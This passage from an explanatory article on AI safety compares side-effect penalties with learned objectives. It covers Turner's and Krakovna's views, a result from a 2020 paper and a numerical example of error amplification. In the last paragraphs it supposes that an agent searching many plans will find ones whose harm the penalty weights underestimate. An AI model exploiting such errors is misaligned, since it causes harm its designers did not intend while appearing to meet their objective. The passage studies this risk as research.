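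The other reply, from the same discussion, is that errors in a penalty's goals should do less harm than errors in an objective. Turner agreed, although he thought that the approach he found most promising would need no value learning. The 2020 paper gives this reply some support. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments, under the future-task reward with a baseline, an agent with no task gains nothing by departing from the baseline behaviour. This holds for any weights, because the agent's reward for each goal is the smaller of two values and so can't exceed the baseline's. Unlike a wrong objective, wrong weights therefore can't by themselves give the agent a reason to do something drastic.

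Errors in a learned objective can also have a larger effect than errors in the weights of a penalty. Suppose 1,000 outcomes are equally good, and a learned objective misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that maximises this objective picks the most overrated outcome, whose error averages 3.24. If the weights of 1,000 goals contain errors of the same kind, the error in a penalty that averages over all the goals has a standard deviation of only about 0.03.

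This comparison makes the penalty look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a designer who forgets about gas forgets it in every goal. Second, the agent searches many plans for one with high reward and low penalty, so it will tend to find plans whose harm the weights underestimate.

The objection is strongest if choosing adequate weights takes as much human input as teaching an agent what to want. Krakovna thought this unlikely. She and her colleagues thought it unclear how well an agent could learn to avoid side effects in general from human oversight alone, and suggested combining oversight with a penalty to reduce the feedback people must give. Their experiments compared baselines and ways of measuring change, but didn't test how much the combination would reduce that feedback.
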